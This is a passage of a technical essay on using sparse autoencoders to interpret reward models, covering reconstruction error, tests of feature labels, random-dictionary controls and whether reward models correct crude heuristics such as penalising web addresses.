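Ma and colleagues' theorem, Korznikov and colleagues' test and *SynthSAEBench* all assume that activations are sums of fixed directions, so the failures they report cannot come from nonlinear storage. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the hard answer was a nonlinear function of the inputs but could be read linearly from the layer they studied. So even if we know that a list of crude features is missing something, the list is not evidence that the better part of a reward model's judgement is stored nonlinearly.

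| Effect | Can it happen if every concept is a direction? | What might recover the missing part |
|---|---|---|
| The sparsity penalty drops behaviour that varies in many directions | Yes | A weaker penalty or more active features |
| Strong concepts displace weak ones | Yes | A training loss that gives more weight to errors that affect the score |
| Common concepts displace rare ones | Yes | A larger dictionary and more examples of the exceptions |
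| The search favours surface cues | Yes | Pairs with small score gaps and examples of every strength |
| The encoder cannot isolate a concept | Sometimes | A different encoder |
| A curve appears as several straight pieces | No | Studying features in groups |

The last row is closest to Gwern's worry. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that SAEs can capture a manifold, a curved shape along which a concept varies, through a group of features that together span the space containing it. The SAE's reconstruction may therefore contain a curve that no single feature represents. If a reward model has a single preference for medium-length responses, a researcher who reads one feature at a time may mistake it for two crude rules, one penalising long responses and the other penalising short ones.

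## Measuring how much of the reward the features account for

A correction that an SAE has missed can affect the score only if it reaches the last layer. There, it must pass through either the features or the reconstruction error, wherever in the network the model computed it. The most direct way to find out how much of a reward model's judgement the features leave out is therefore to measure how much the error contributes to the score.

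### Splitting the gap between two responses

At the last layer, the score is the sum of each feature's strength times w·d (where d is the feature's direction), a constant, and w·(reconstruction error). Since only differences between scores matter, it is more useful to split the gap between two responses, A and B, to the same prompt:

r(A) − r(B) = (w·d₁)(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + (w·d₂)(f₂(A) − f₂(B)) + … + w·(error(A) − error(B))

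The constant cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. As Nadaf notes, w·d depends only on the SAE and the output weights, so a researcher can list its value for every feature in a dictionary without running the model. However, a feature with a large w·d contributes nothing to the reward gap if it is equally strong in both responses.

In this invented example, the user asked for a web address. Response A contains one and response B does not. Their final activations are (4, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and w is (−0.5, 0.5, 2). The SAE has learned features for the first two coordinates but not for the third, which represents whether the response gives the requested address. It therefore always returns the third coordinate's average value, 0.5.

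| Part of the score | Response A | Response B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Web address" | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| "Answers the question" | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Constant | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | +1.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Total | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The squared distances of the two activations from their mean add up to 10.5, and the SAE misses 0.5 of that, so it explains 95 percent of the variance. Yet B scores 1 point higher than A when the reward is computed from the features alone, and 1 point lower under the model itself. Someone who read only the features would conclude that this model lowers the reward for an address the user wanted.

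The share of variance explained is a poor guide because the score depends on a single direction, w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an average direction holds about 0.024 percent of the variance, so an unexplained 5 percent could be all the variance along about 205 such directions, possibly including w. If the SAE's losses were instead spread evenly over all directions, little of the variance along w would be lost and most rankings would stay the same. Telling these cases apart requires computing w·(reconstruction error) on real pairs.

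The sign of the error's contribution matters as much as its size. If the error lowers the score of every response with an address, the SAE has understated the penalty, which is probably what happened with the features Riggs removed. If the error raises the score only when the user asked for the address, it contains a correction to the penalty. An average over all pairs would mix these two effects, so researchers should calculate the error's contribution separately for ordinary cases and exceptions.

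The split works best for a reward model with one fixed direction w. ArmoRM, one of the two models Nadaf examined, combines 19 outputs in proportions that depend on the prompt, so a feature can matter more for one prompt than for another. Nadaf approximates w by averaging the directions for the 19 outputs.

Nadaf also proposes measuring how few features account for most of the variation in reward, but had not yet run the experiment. The result would help in interpreting findings like Riggs's. A dictionary of 32,000 features could reproduce the reward score very well even if the dozen features in a write-up accounted for little of its variation. If those dozen accounted for nearly all of the variation, the reward model would be about as crude as they suggest.

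### Rerunning the model from the reconstruction

At earlier layers, where this sum does not apply, a researcher can run the reward model up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation at every token position with the SAE's reconstruction, and then run the remaining layers. The difference between the new scores and the original ones shows how leaving out the SAE's reconstruction error affects the reward.

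The better way to compare the patched model with the original is to measure how often they choose the same response and how much the score gaps change. The patched model's accuracy on human preference data is not enough, because the two models may get different pairs right. If the original agrees with people on 750 of 1,000 pairs and the patched model on 740, their choices could differ on as few as 10 pairs or as many as 510.

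Exceptions need their own count. If only 1 percent of pairs involve an address that the user asked for, a patched model could choose wrongly on all of them and still agree with the original 99 percent of the time. There are three results to look for:

- The patched model agrees with the original on the exceptions too. Any correction then passes through the SAE's features, either as a feature of its own or when later layers combine several.
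- It agrees on ordinary pairs but not on the exceptions. The correction was probably in the error.
- It disagrees on both. The SAE is too inaccurate at this layer to settle the question, which is a real possibility for Riggs and Brinkmann's layer 20.

A poor result can also have causes other than missing concepts. For example, the reconstruction may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Engels and colleagues recount that Gurnee found that SAE errors raised a language model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. Later researchers found no such excess when they compared the errors with shifts from one real activation towards another. A shift of that kind, matched in size to the error, is therefore a sensible control.

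Another possible cause is that the SAE comes from a different model. *SteerRM* (2026), which uses SAEs to remove biases from reward models, takes its SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Training on preferences changes a model's activations, so these SAEs may reconstruct a reward model's activations less well than the base model's. *SteerRM* checks for this by comparing how well SAEs from two positions in the network preserve the reward model's behaviour.

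### When an SAE can stand in for the model

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the replacement test into a mathematical guarantee for language models. They first run the SAE on a calibration text and record every feature that is among the 64 strongest at some point. These features form a pool. They then replace the activation at one layer with a reconstruction that uses only features from the pool, at most 64 at a time, and measure three things on new text. With a chosen level of confidence,

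original model's loss ≤ patched model's loss + average change in loss + R × (share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool) + sampling margin

Here "loss" is the average penalty for poor next-token predictions, in bits, and R is the difference between its highest and lowest possible values. First, the original model's loss can exceed that of a model using the full SAE by at most the average change that reconstruction causes. Restricting the SAE to the pool then changes the loss only on inputs that need a feature outside the pool, and by at most R on each. The sampling margin shrinks as the test text grows.

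This limit is useful as a check on the SAE, because it is low only if reconstruction does little damage. Anyone with the original model can measure its loss directly, so the limit is not useful as an estimate of that loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal pass an SAE if the limit is below the loss from treating all tokens as equally likely, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B.

The table shows their results for five layers of that model. Without patching, the model has a loss of 5.29 bits and scores 63.4 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. The last column gives the limiting value for unlimited test text.

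| Layer | Loss after patching | Same top next token as the original | HellaSwag accuracy | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | 27.3% | 26.3 (fails) |
| 12 | 12.1 | 15% | 30.6% | 19.3 (fails) |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 44.1% | 12.5 (passes) |
| 28 | 7.8 | 50% | 56.2% | 10.5 (passes) |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 58.2% | 7.2 (passes) |

The standard for passing is low. The SAE at layer 20 passes even though the patched model's most likely next token matches the original's only about a third of the time, so a researcher could not treat its features as a nearly complete account of how the model makes its predictions.

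An SAE's failure is also hard to interpret. The SAEs for Llama 3 normally use 192 features at a time, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64 so that they could compare models on equal terms, and that restriction may have caused some of the damage at early layers. They also found that later layers amplified errors introduced early on, while errors introduced at layers 24 to 30 grew little. The layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small, so depth alone does not show whether an SAE is trustworthy.

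One of their additional tests shows that an average can reveal little about rare features. At layer 30, they removed every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in 2.24 million tokens of calibration text, which left 86 percent of the dictionary. About 89 percent of test inputs had used at least one of the removed features, yet the patched model's average next-token loss rose by only 0.0001 bits. A feature for requested web addresses could matter just as little to a reward model's average score and still determine which response the model prefers in pairs where such an address appears.

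The guarantee covers next-token loss, not reward. For a reward model, a simpler one is available from Hoeffding's inequality, the statistical result behind the sampling margin. If the original and patched models choose differently on some share of N independent test pairs, then with 95 percent confidence the true share is at most

observed share + √(1.5 / N)

With 1,000 pairs, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so if the observed disagreement is 5 percent, the true rate is at most 8.9 percent. With 100 exceptions, the margin is 12.2 points. A tight guarantee for the exceptions requires many of them, because adding ordinary pairs does not narrow that margin.

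### What the reconstruction error contains

If the error turns out to matter, the next step is to learn what is in it. Engels and colleagues studied this in the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations. They looked for the matrix B that best predicts an SAE's error from the activation x itself:

error ≈ Bx

They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. This linear prediction explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It explained less for larger dictionaries and for SAEs that use more features at once. One would expect this if much of the predictable part of the error consists of directions the SAE has not yet learned, since a larger dictionary learns more of them.

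Engels and colleagues call the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the average number of active features was held fixed. If that trend continues, enlarging the dictionary will recover missing features but will not remove all of the error. A better method of choosing feature strengths cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

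Both parts affect how well the model predicts text. When the researchers restored one part to the reconstruction at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, next-token loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. The effect on a reward model could be larger or smaller, depending on how each part lines up with the directions that determine the score.

Nonlinear error is the part of the SAE's error that no matrix can predict from the activation at the same layer. It is different from the hidden nonlinear computation that Gwern suspected, and an SAE can create it even when the model has stored everything as directions. Suppose a feature's true strength is 0, 1 or 3, and the SAE's sparsity penalty makes it return 0, 0 or 2. The errors are 0, 1 and 1, which don't fall on a straight line when plotted against the true strength, because of the SAE's threshold.

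The linear part of the error can also contain the result of a nonlinear computation. Suppose the model has combined "address" with "asked for" nonlinearly and stored the result in a direction of its own, v. If the SAE has no feature for v, its reconstruction lacks the activation's component along v. A matrix can predict that component from the activation if v does not overlap much with other directions, so the correction would be in the linear part. If the model instead combines the two concepts in a later layer, the correction is in neither part, because the model has not computed it yet.

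Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. To test their method, they took an SAE's reconstructions, whose directions they knew, and treated them as real activations. They ran these through the SAE again, adding random noise to its input or output. Noise in the output appeared mainly as nonlinear error, while noise in the input appeared mainly as linear error. But the method did not work as expected on artificial sums of random directions, so the interpretation depends on real activations resembling SAE reconstructions.

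The division is not clean in practice. A new SAE trained on the linear part of the error explained 46 percent of its variance, and one trained on the nonlinear part explained 41 percent. If the nonlinear part consisted only of the first SAE's mistakes, a new SAE should explain much less of it than of the linear part.

The linear part is easier to investigate. At the last layer, it contributes w·Bx to the score, which is the dot product of the activation with one fixed vector. A researcher can rank responses by this number and read those whose scores it raises or lowers most. If the top of the list consists of useful web addresses, the dictionary is probably missing the correction.

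### Building a reward model out of features

Another approach is to build a new reward model that scores responses using only SAE features. If it works as well as an ordinary one, such features can express everything needed to score responses well.

SARM, a reward model that Zhang and colleagues built as a weighted sum of SAE features, outscored a larger ordinary reward model on RewardBench 2. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the ordinary models' scores come from a public leaderboard and those models were trained differently from SARM. But there is no sign that adding up features makes a reward model much less accurate.

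The score depends on how much processing the network does before the features are summed. In a smaller version, based on a language model with 28 layers, features from layer 7 scored only 36.2, while those from layer 14 scored 62.5 and those from the last layer 62.9. The number of active features made little difference, with 48 scoring 62.0 and 240 scoring 62.9. A few dozen features can therefore score about as well as a few hundred, once the network has done enough processing to produce useful ones.

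SARM's accuracy is weaker evidence about the meaning of its features. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell by about 5 points, from 73.6 to 68.4, so most of the accuracy did not depend on the learned features. The layers below the SAE were still being trained on preferences, and they probably adapted to whichever encoder they were given.

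SARM's feature labels sound less crude than those in Riggs's list. Features labelled "ethical considerations" and "calculations and programming" raise the score, and one labelled "harmful actions and advice" lowers it. But a bonus for technical content is also a heuristic, and one of the three examples shown for "ethical considerations" has more to do with politeness than ethics: "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

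In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged and trained only a small scorer on top of it. They selected 128 SAE features that were active more often on preferred responses and 128 more often active on rejected ones. They then took the dot product of the original activation with each feature's direction, instead of using the strengths the SAE assigned to the features, and fed the 256 results into a small neural network.

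The table compares this design with three alternatives on Gemma 2 9B. It gives the percentage of pairs each scorer ranked correctly on two safety datasets and one truthfulness dataset.

| Input to the scorer | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of SAE features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Dot products with selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
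| Full activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The selected directions perform almost as well as the full activation. Liu and colleagues also compared SparseRM, which uses these directions, with a standard reward model by using each to filter training data for a chatbot. The chatbot scored 79.9 on SafeRLHF with SparseRM and 78.7 with the standard model. On the stricter TruthfulQA measure, the scores were 65.2 and 62.5.

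This is weaker evidence about SAE features than it seems, because a dot product with the original activation includes everything that lies along a direction, even what the SAE would have assigned to other features or left in the error. The feature strengths, which researchers use to interpret a model, did about 2 points worse than the dot products and no better overall than random directions. The small neural network can also combine its inputs nonlinearly. SparseRM therefore shows that a few hundred directions can carry enough information for these tasks, but not that the features' strengths add up to a good score. The tasks are also narrow, so good results may not carry over to judging which of two helpful answers is better.

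Even a scorer that used only feature strengths and lost no accuracy would not show how the original reward model works. Suppose the original gives a response a higher score for including a web address the user asked for, and does so using a direction that the SAE missed. A new scorer could get nearly the same results by rewarding addresses whenever a feature for the word "link" is active on the prompt. The two would disagree when a user asked where to read more without using that word. The same problem applies to the features in Movva and colleagues' study, which on average achieved 67 percent of a reward model's gain over chance without using the model's activations. Features that are sufficient for a new scorer may be the ones the original model uses, but only interventions on the original can confirm this.

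## Testing the label on a feature and comparing with random dictionaries

A label such as "penalises web addresses" combines a claim about when a feature is active with a claim about how it affects the score. Ablation tests only the claim about the score. The claim about when the feature is active often rests on somebody reading a few examples, and an error there can make the reward model look cruder or more sensible than it is. For example, the feature labelled "penalises web addresses" might actually respond to invented sources, which are more sensible to penalise, while a feature labelled "good reasoning" might respond to the word "wait".

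Riggs tested the web-address features on made-up addresses, which fit both "web address" and "invented source". Other texts would separate the two labels:

| Text | If the feature detects web addresses | If it detects invented sources |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up address | Active | Active |
| A real, working address | Active | Inactive |
| A made-up book, with no address | Inactive | Active |
| A real book, with no address | Inactive | Inactive |

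It helps to start with a careful label. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a language model that detects AI-written text and, like a reward model, turns a text into one number. To label a feature, they showed another language model 10 documents from across the feature's range of strengths, including some where it was inactive. That model then predicted, from the label alone, how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents. They kept a feature only if the predicted and real strengths had a rank correlation of about 0.7 or more. Dropping the rest only slightly lowered the F1 score of a classifier built from the detector's features, from 97.5 to 96.8 on familiar kinds of text.

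A label can pass this test and still be wrong. If most web addresses in the documents belong to invented sources, the labels "web addresses" and "invented sources" predict the feature's activity about equally well. To choose between them, researchers have to write texts that contain one without the other, such as a real source with a web address or an invented source without one.

### Inserting the trigger tokens

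Ma and colleagues developed a procedure for testing feature labels while studying supposed reasoning features in six language models. From each SAE they took the 100 features that best separated worked solutions from ordinary web text, by Cohen's d. *SAFER* picked its safety features similarly, by comparing chosen with rejected responses, and then kept those that GPT-4o rated most relevant to safety. The same doubts therefore apply to features found in reward models.

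Ma and colleagues first found the tokens that activate a feature most strongly, then inserted them into unrelated text, usually three tokens in a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or adding pairs and triples that often occur together. For each method they compared 500 changed passages with 500 unchanged ones, and classified the feature by the method with the largest effect. The last column gives the range over their 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and dataset.

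| Class | Cohen's d | p-value | Share of the 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | Below 0.01 | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.01 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | Below 0.05 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | | 10–55% |

Depending on the configuration, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates responded at least weakly to the inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues ran eight more configurations, bringing the total to 22, with three other models and two other ways of ranking features, and the range widened to between 43 and 96 percent. The share that responded strongly varied much more. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8 percent of the candidates were fully token-driven.

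Chance explains little of this, because with 500 passages in each group, a d of 0.2 would arise by chance in roughly one in a thousand comparisons. Choosing the best of eight methods would therefore produce few false positives. A more serious problem is that the comparison passages had nothing inserted. Some features might respond to any disruption of the text, and inserting random tokens would show how many do.

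A feature that responds to tokens may also respond to something else. In the main configuration with the fewest token-driven candidates, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning texts. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts, so for a typical feature the tokens accounted for only part of the difference.

Whether a feature's response to inserted tokens counts against its label depends on what the label describes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that a test should hold constant whatever the label implies is irrelevant. A feature labelled as detecting particular words doesn't have to stay active when those words are replaced. If "://" in a cake recipe activates Riggs's web-address feature, that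 supports the label, but if it activates a feature labelled "unreliable source", that is evidence against the label.

### Writing counterexamples

Features that do not respond to inserted tokens might still respond to a style of writing. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these features per configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and the texts that activated it most, and had it guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

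- A text that fits the guessed pattern but contains no reasoning. It counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on reasoning texts.
- A paraphrase of a strongly activating text that keeps the reasoning but changes the wording. It counted if the activation fell below a tenth of that threshold, or 5 percent of the maximum.

For a feature with a maximum of 100, the first kind had to exceed 50 and the second had to stay below 5. Gemini wrote five of each kind per round. It stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds, then gave a verdict on the feature.

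One feature turned out to respond to words such as "separately" and "individually". It was strongly active on advice about wrapping plates separately before moving house, but inactive on a paraphrased calculation of the time between half past ten and noon. The paraphrase still explained how to add up the minutes.

None of the 248 features that Ma and colleagues tested this way passed as a reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 126 features from the additional configurations passed either.

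This test is demanding, because a feature that responded correctly to 90 percent of the paraphrases would still fail on at least three of 50 about 89 percent of the time. Most of the features did worse than 90 percent, though. Ma and colleagues report search lengths for 153 features, and three quarters of those searches ended within two rounds, so at least three in ten texts of each kind had made the feature fail. A study of a reward model would be more informative if it reported these failure rates rather than a single verdict.

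Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One text that supposedly contained no reasoning described how to check whether car tyres need air, starting with the recommended pressure on the door label. A feature for planning a task should be active there. One paraphrase turned a plan for working out where ethical risks arise into a statement of where they arise, which arguably removed the reasoning. Gemini also judged the features using counterexamples it had written itself. A safer test would have people check each text without knowing whether it activated the feature.

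A feature can also miss a paraphrase even when its label is right. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Among 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. When people compared the new texts that had not activated the feature with the originals, they rated 79 percent indistinguishable, against 83 percent for texts that had activated it. So about 6 percent of these features had a clear meaning but missed much of the text that fitted it. On average, features in larger dictionaries were active on a smaller share of the new texts.

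In a TopK SAE, a feature can also drop out because others outrank it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples of rare features that ranked in the top k on a text but not on its paraphrase, although the content was recognisably the same. Checking the feature's strength before the cut-off would show whether it stopped responding or was only outranked.

### What a failed label says about the model

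Ma and colleagues warn that their results concern single features. A model's reasoning could be spread over many features, or stored nonlinearly so that no single feature captures it. A feature could also respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning.

The paper reports that, before any intervention, Gemma 3 12B solved 27 percent of the problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model could not do that by guessing or by detecting phrases such as "First, I need to", so the failures cannot mean that the models do not reason. The model must compute something that no single one of the 100 candidate features represents, perhaps because the sparsity penalty favours cues over more varied behaviour.

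The same thing could happen in a reward model. Suppose it subtracts 2 points for any web address, then adds 1 point if the user asked for a source, 1 if the address matches the topic and 1 if the site is reliable. An address that meets all three conditions gains 1 point overall, and one that meets none loses 2. No single feature would pass as "useful link". The feature for requested sources would also be active when the address is on the wrong topic, and the feature for matching topics would also be active when the user didn't want a link. Testing each feature separately would find a convincing label only for the penalty, even though the model scores addresses sensibly and every part of the calculation is linear.

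The argument does not always apply to reward models. We know that Gemma can reason because it solves problems. But if a reward model gives bad scores to useful links, it has no good judgement of them to explain, and we should expect a "useful link" feature to fail.

A feature that fails its label test may still influence the output. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features that respond to one token with other features of similar strength at the same positions. Removing the single-token features damaged the model's predictions more, even among the weakest quarter. Ma and colleagues found that strongly amplifying one of their candidate features cut Gemma's accuracy on difficult science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent, though amplification that strong might have damaged the model regardless of what the feature represented. A researcher who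 finds that a "good reasoning" feature actually responds to "wait" should therefore relabel it and keep it on the list, because if ablating it changes the reward, the reward model is sensitive to "wait".

### When "good reasoning" means a finished solution

The wrong label can also come from the data. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on these solutions and trained an SAE on its activations.

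The silhouette score measures how well the features separate the two groups. It is about 0 when the groups overlap and 1 when they are completely distinct. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. Keeping only the features that individually separated the groups, and projecting those into a simpler space, raised it to 0.79. The higher score does not by itself show that these features represent "good reasoning".

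Nagilla and colleagues then checked how well simple classifiers could separate the same solutions without using any activations. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer phrases | 0.83 |
| Length, a completed reasoning section and a boxed final answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

Of the high-reward solutions, 99 percent had a boxed final answer, compared with 69 percent of the low-reward ones. All the high-reward solutions had a complete reasoning section, but 17 percent of the low-reward ones did not. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that the features mostly tracked whether the solution was complete.

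That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the table supports. The three signs of completeness account for a little over half of the word classifier's advantage over chance, and their AUC varied widely between test splits. Removing answer phrases barely affected the word classifier, so the groups must also differ in other vocabulary, perhaps because they cover different topics. Whether the difference is completeness or topic, it undermines the label "good reasoning", because a classifier can separate the groups without assessing the reasoning.

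The 0.79 is also inflated, because the researchers used the same solutions to select the features and to measure the separation. When they repeated the analysis with a public SAE trained on ordinary text, no feature separated the groups well enough to be selected.

The study shows which features are associated with a high reward, but not how a reward model produces one, because the activations came from a language model that had not assigned the rewards. Completeness may also be a good reason for a higher score, since an unfinished solution is less useful. One could test whether a feature tracks anything beyond completeness by comparing only finished solutions of similar length. About 990 of the high-reward solutions and 690 of the low-reward ones had boxed answers, so there was enough data to try this.

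### Dictionaries with random parts

A feature with a convincing label may still tell us little about the model if a partly random dictionary would have produced one just as convincing. Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the tests on artificial activations, trained three kinds of restricted SAE on real language models:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every feature keeps a random direction, and the SAE learns only when to activate it.
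- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Korznikov and colleagues compared random dictionaries with fully trained SAEs on four measures, including interpretability, probing and editing. To test interpretability, one language model labelled a feature and another used the label to predict which passages would activate it. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

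| Measure | Fully trained | Best restricted SAE | Type of restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |

These are the best results on each measure, and no restricted SAE matched the trained one on all of them. The frozen decoder scored only about 0.56 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder 0.66 on probing. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained.

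The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because its directions can move during training. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction. In the 2,304-dimensional space of the main experiment, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these SAEs had plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and it fell to 0.56 when the directions could not move at all. Learned directions therefore help with editing, but most of the benefit comes from small movements.

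The frozen encoder is the most useful comparison for testing labels. A label describes what activates a feature, and the SAE can still learn that under the other two restrictions. Only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's features had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. A high score is therefore some evidence that the SAE has learned a coherent activation pattern, but weak evidence that the model uses the feature's direction. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a rejection of SAEs.

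Another comparison randomises the model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the features were about as easy to label as those from the trained models. But features in every layer of the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range.

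A randomised reward model would probably also contain a feature for "://", because those characters appear in the text. Evidence that a reward model has learned anything about web addresses therefore has to come from how much the feature changes the score, not from the feature's existence.

### What to run on a reward model

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the restricted SAEs on the same data and with the same settings as the main one, repeating the training with several random seeds, and comparing each measure separately. The amount of computation is manageable, since each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU with 500 million tokens, four times as many tokens as Riggs and Brinkmann used.

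A reward-model study should repeat the whole search with each dictionary, from choosing the influential features to labelling them, and the person who labels them should not know which dictionary they came from. The study should then compare how well the labels predict activation on new texts, how much the top features change the score, and what share of them have crude labels. Four comparisons would be useful:

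| Compare the main SAE's features with | A clear difference means | No difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Features from SAEs with frozen parts | Training the SAE found better units for explaining the score | The labels and effects do not show that these are the model's own units |
| Features from the same model before preference training | Preference training changed what the model represents | The features were already in the language model, though their effect on the score may be new |
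| Features from a randomised reward model | The features depend on something the model learned | The features may reflect only the text |
| Random features of similar frequency and strength | Ablating the chosen features has a specific effect | Ablating any similar features would change the score as much |

The second comparison matters because features can predict an outcome well even when they come from a model that wasn't trained to predict it. On one set of unfamiliar texts, Dugan and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 83 percent with features from the trained detector and 94 percent with features from the language model the detector was based on.

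*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives an example of the last comparison. Ablating nine chosen features cut a language model's accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 percent. Ablating nine random features of similar frequency and strength, repeated 20 times, left it at 93.6 percent on average. In a reward model, the test would measure the change in score. Removing Riggs's "I don't know" feature raised one response's score by 1.2 points. That effect would be specific to the feature if removing similar random features typically changed the score by 0.1, but not if it changed the score by 1.0. Because Riggs chose features for their large effects, the comparison should use responses that weren't used to choose them.

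The ablation should leave the reconstruction error in place, as Lamsiyah and colleagues advise, by subtracting the feature's strength times its direction from the original activation. Replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction would also remove everything the SAE had missed, so the change in score would combine the effects of both removals.

If the main SAE and the frozen ones produce equally crude lists, the crudeness could come from the text, the search or the labelling, and the list would be poor evidence about how the reward model scores. The model might still score crudely, because Riggs's edits to responses changed the score without an SAE. If the main SAE does clearly better and the web-address label holds up against the counterexamples, the model probably has a penalty for web addresses. But these tests cover only the features on the list, so they would not detect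 a later layer that cancels the penalty when the user asked for the address.

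## Testing whether other computations correct the heuristic

The easiest way to check whether a reward model corrects a heuristic is to give it responses with useful addresses and see how it ranks them, which doesn't require an SAE.

### Ordinary pairs where the heuristic is wrong

The best test data are ordinary preference pairs, such as the exceptions in HH that nostalgebraist proposed checking, where annotators chose the response with an address. The pairs should come from outside the training set, because a model can memorise individual exceptions without learning when addresses are useful.

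If the model ranks most of these pairs wrongly, it doesn't fully correct the heuristic. But even a perfect judge would disagree with some of the labels, because selecting pairs by their labels also selects labelling errors. Suppose that 1,000 pairs have an address in only one response, that this response is really the worse one in 800 of them, and that 10 percent of labels are wrong. Annotators will have preferred the response with the address in 180 pairs where it was better and in 80 where it was worse. A perfect judge would agree with only 69 percent of those 260 labels, but with 97 percent of the other 740, and so would seem biased against addresses. Researchers should therefore recheck the labels on the exceptions before using them as a test.

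Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this for style in *BiasReducer*. They gave five reward models human preference pairs in which length and formatting favoured the rejected response. The models ranked 20 to 51 percent of the pairs correctly, averaging 33 percent, while guessing would get 50 percent. Labelling errors could explain the average only if they affected two thirds of the pairs. So the models did not fully correct their preference for style on these pairs.

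The researchers then reduced the part of the output weights w that lay along directions for length and similar traits, leaving the rest of the network alone. They limited each edit so that accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by no more than a set amount. Accuracy on the style pairs rose by 18 points on average, to about 51 percent. Much of that gain could come simply from weakening a cue that was always wrong on these pairs. However, one model, InternLM2-7B, went from 51 to 70 percent. Its final activation probably already contained information about which response was better, and the original weights let style outweigh it. (The edit could also have turned the preference for style into a dislike of it, which would do well on this test too.)

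A correct ranking doesn't prove that the model corrected the heuristic either. Suppose a response loses 2 points for its address and gains 3 for a thorough explanation that the other response lacks. It wins by 1 point but would have won by 3 without the address, so the explanation outweighed the penalty, but the model didn't correct it. Researchers can test for a correction by deleting the address and scoring the response again. If the user needed the address, a model that corrects the heuristic should give the shortened response a lower score.

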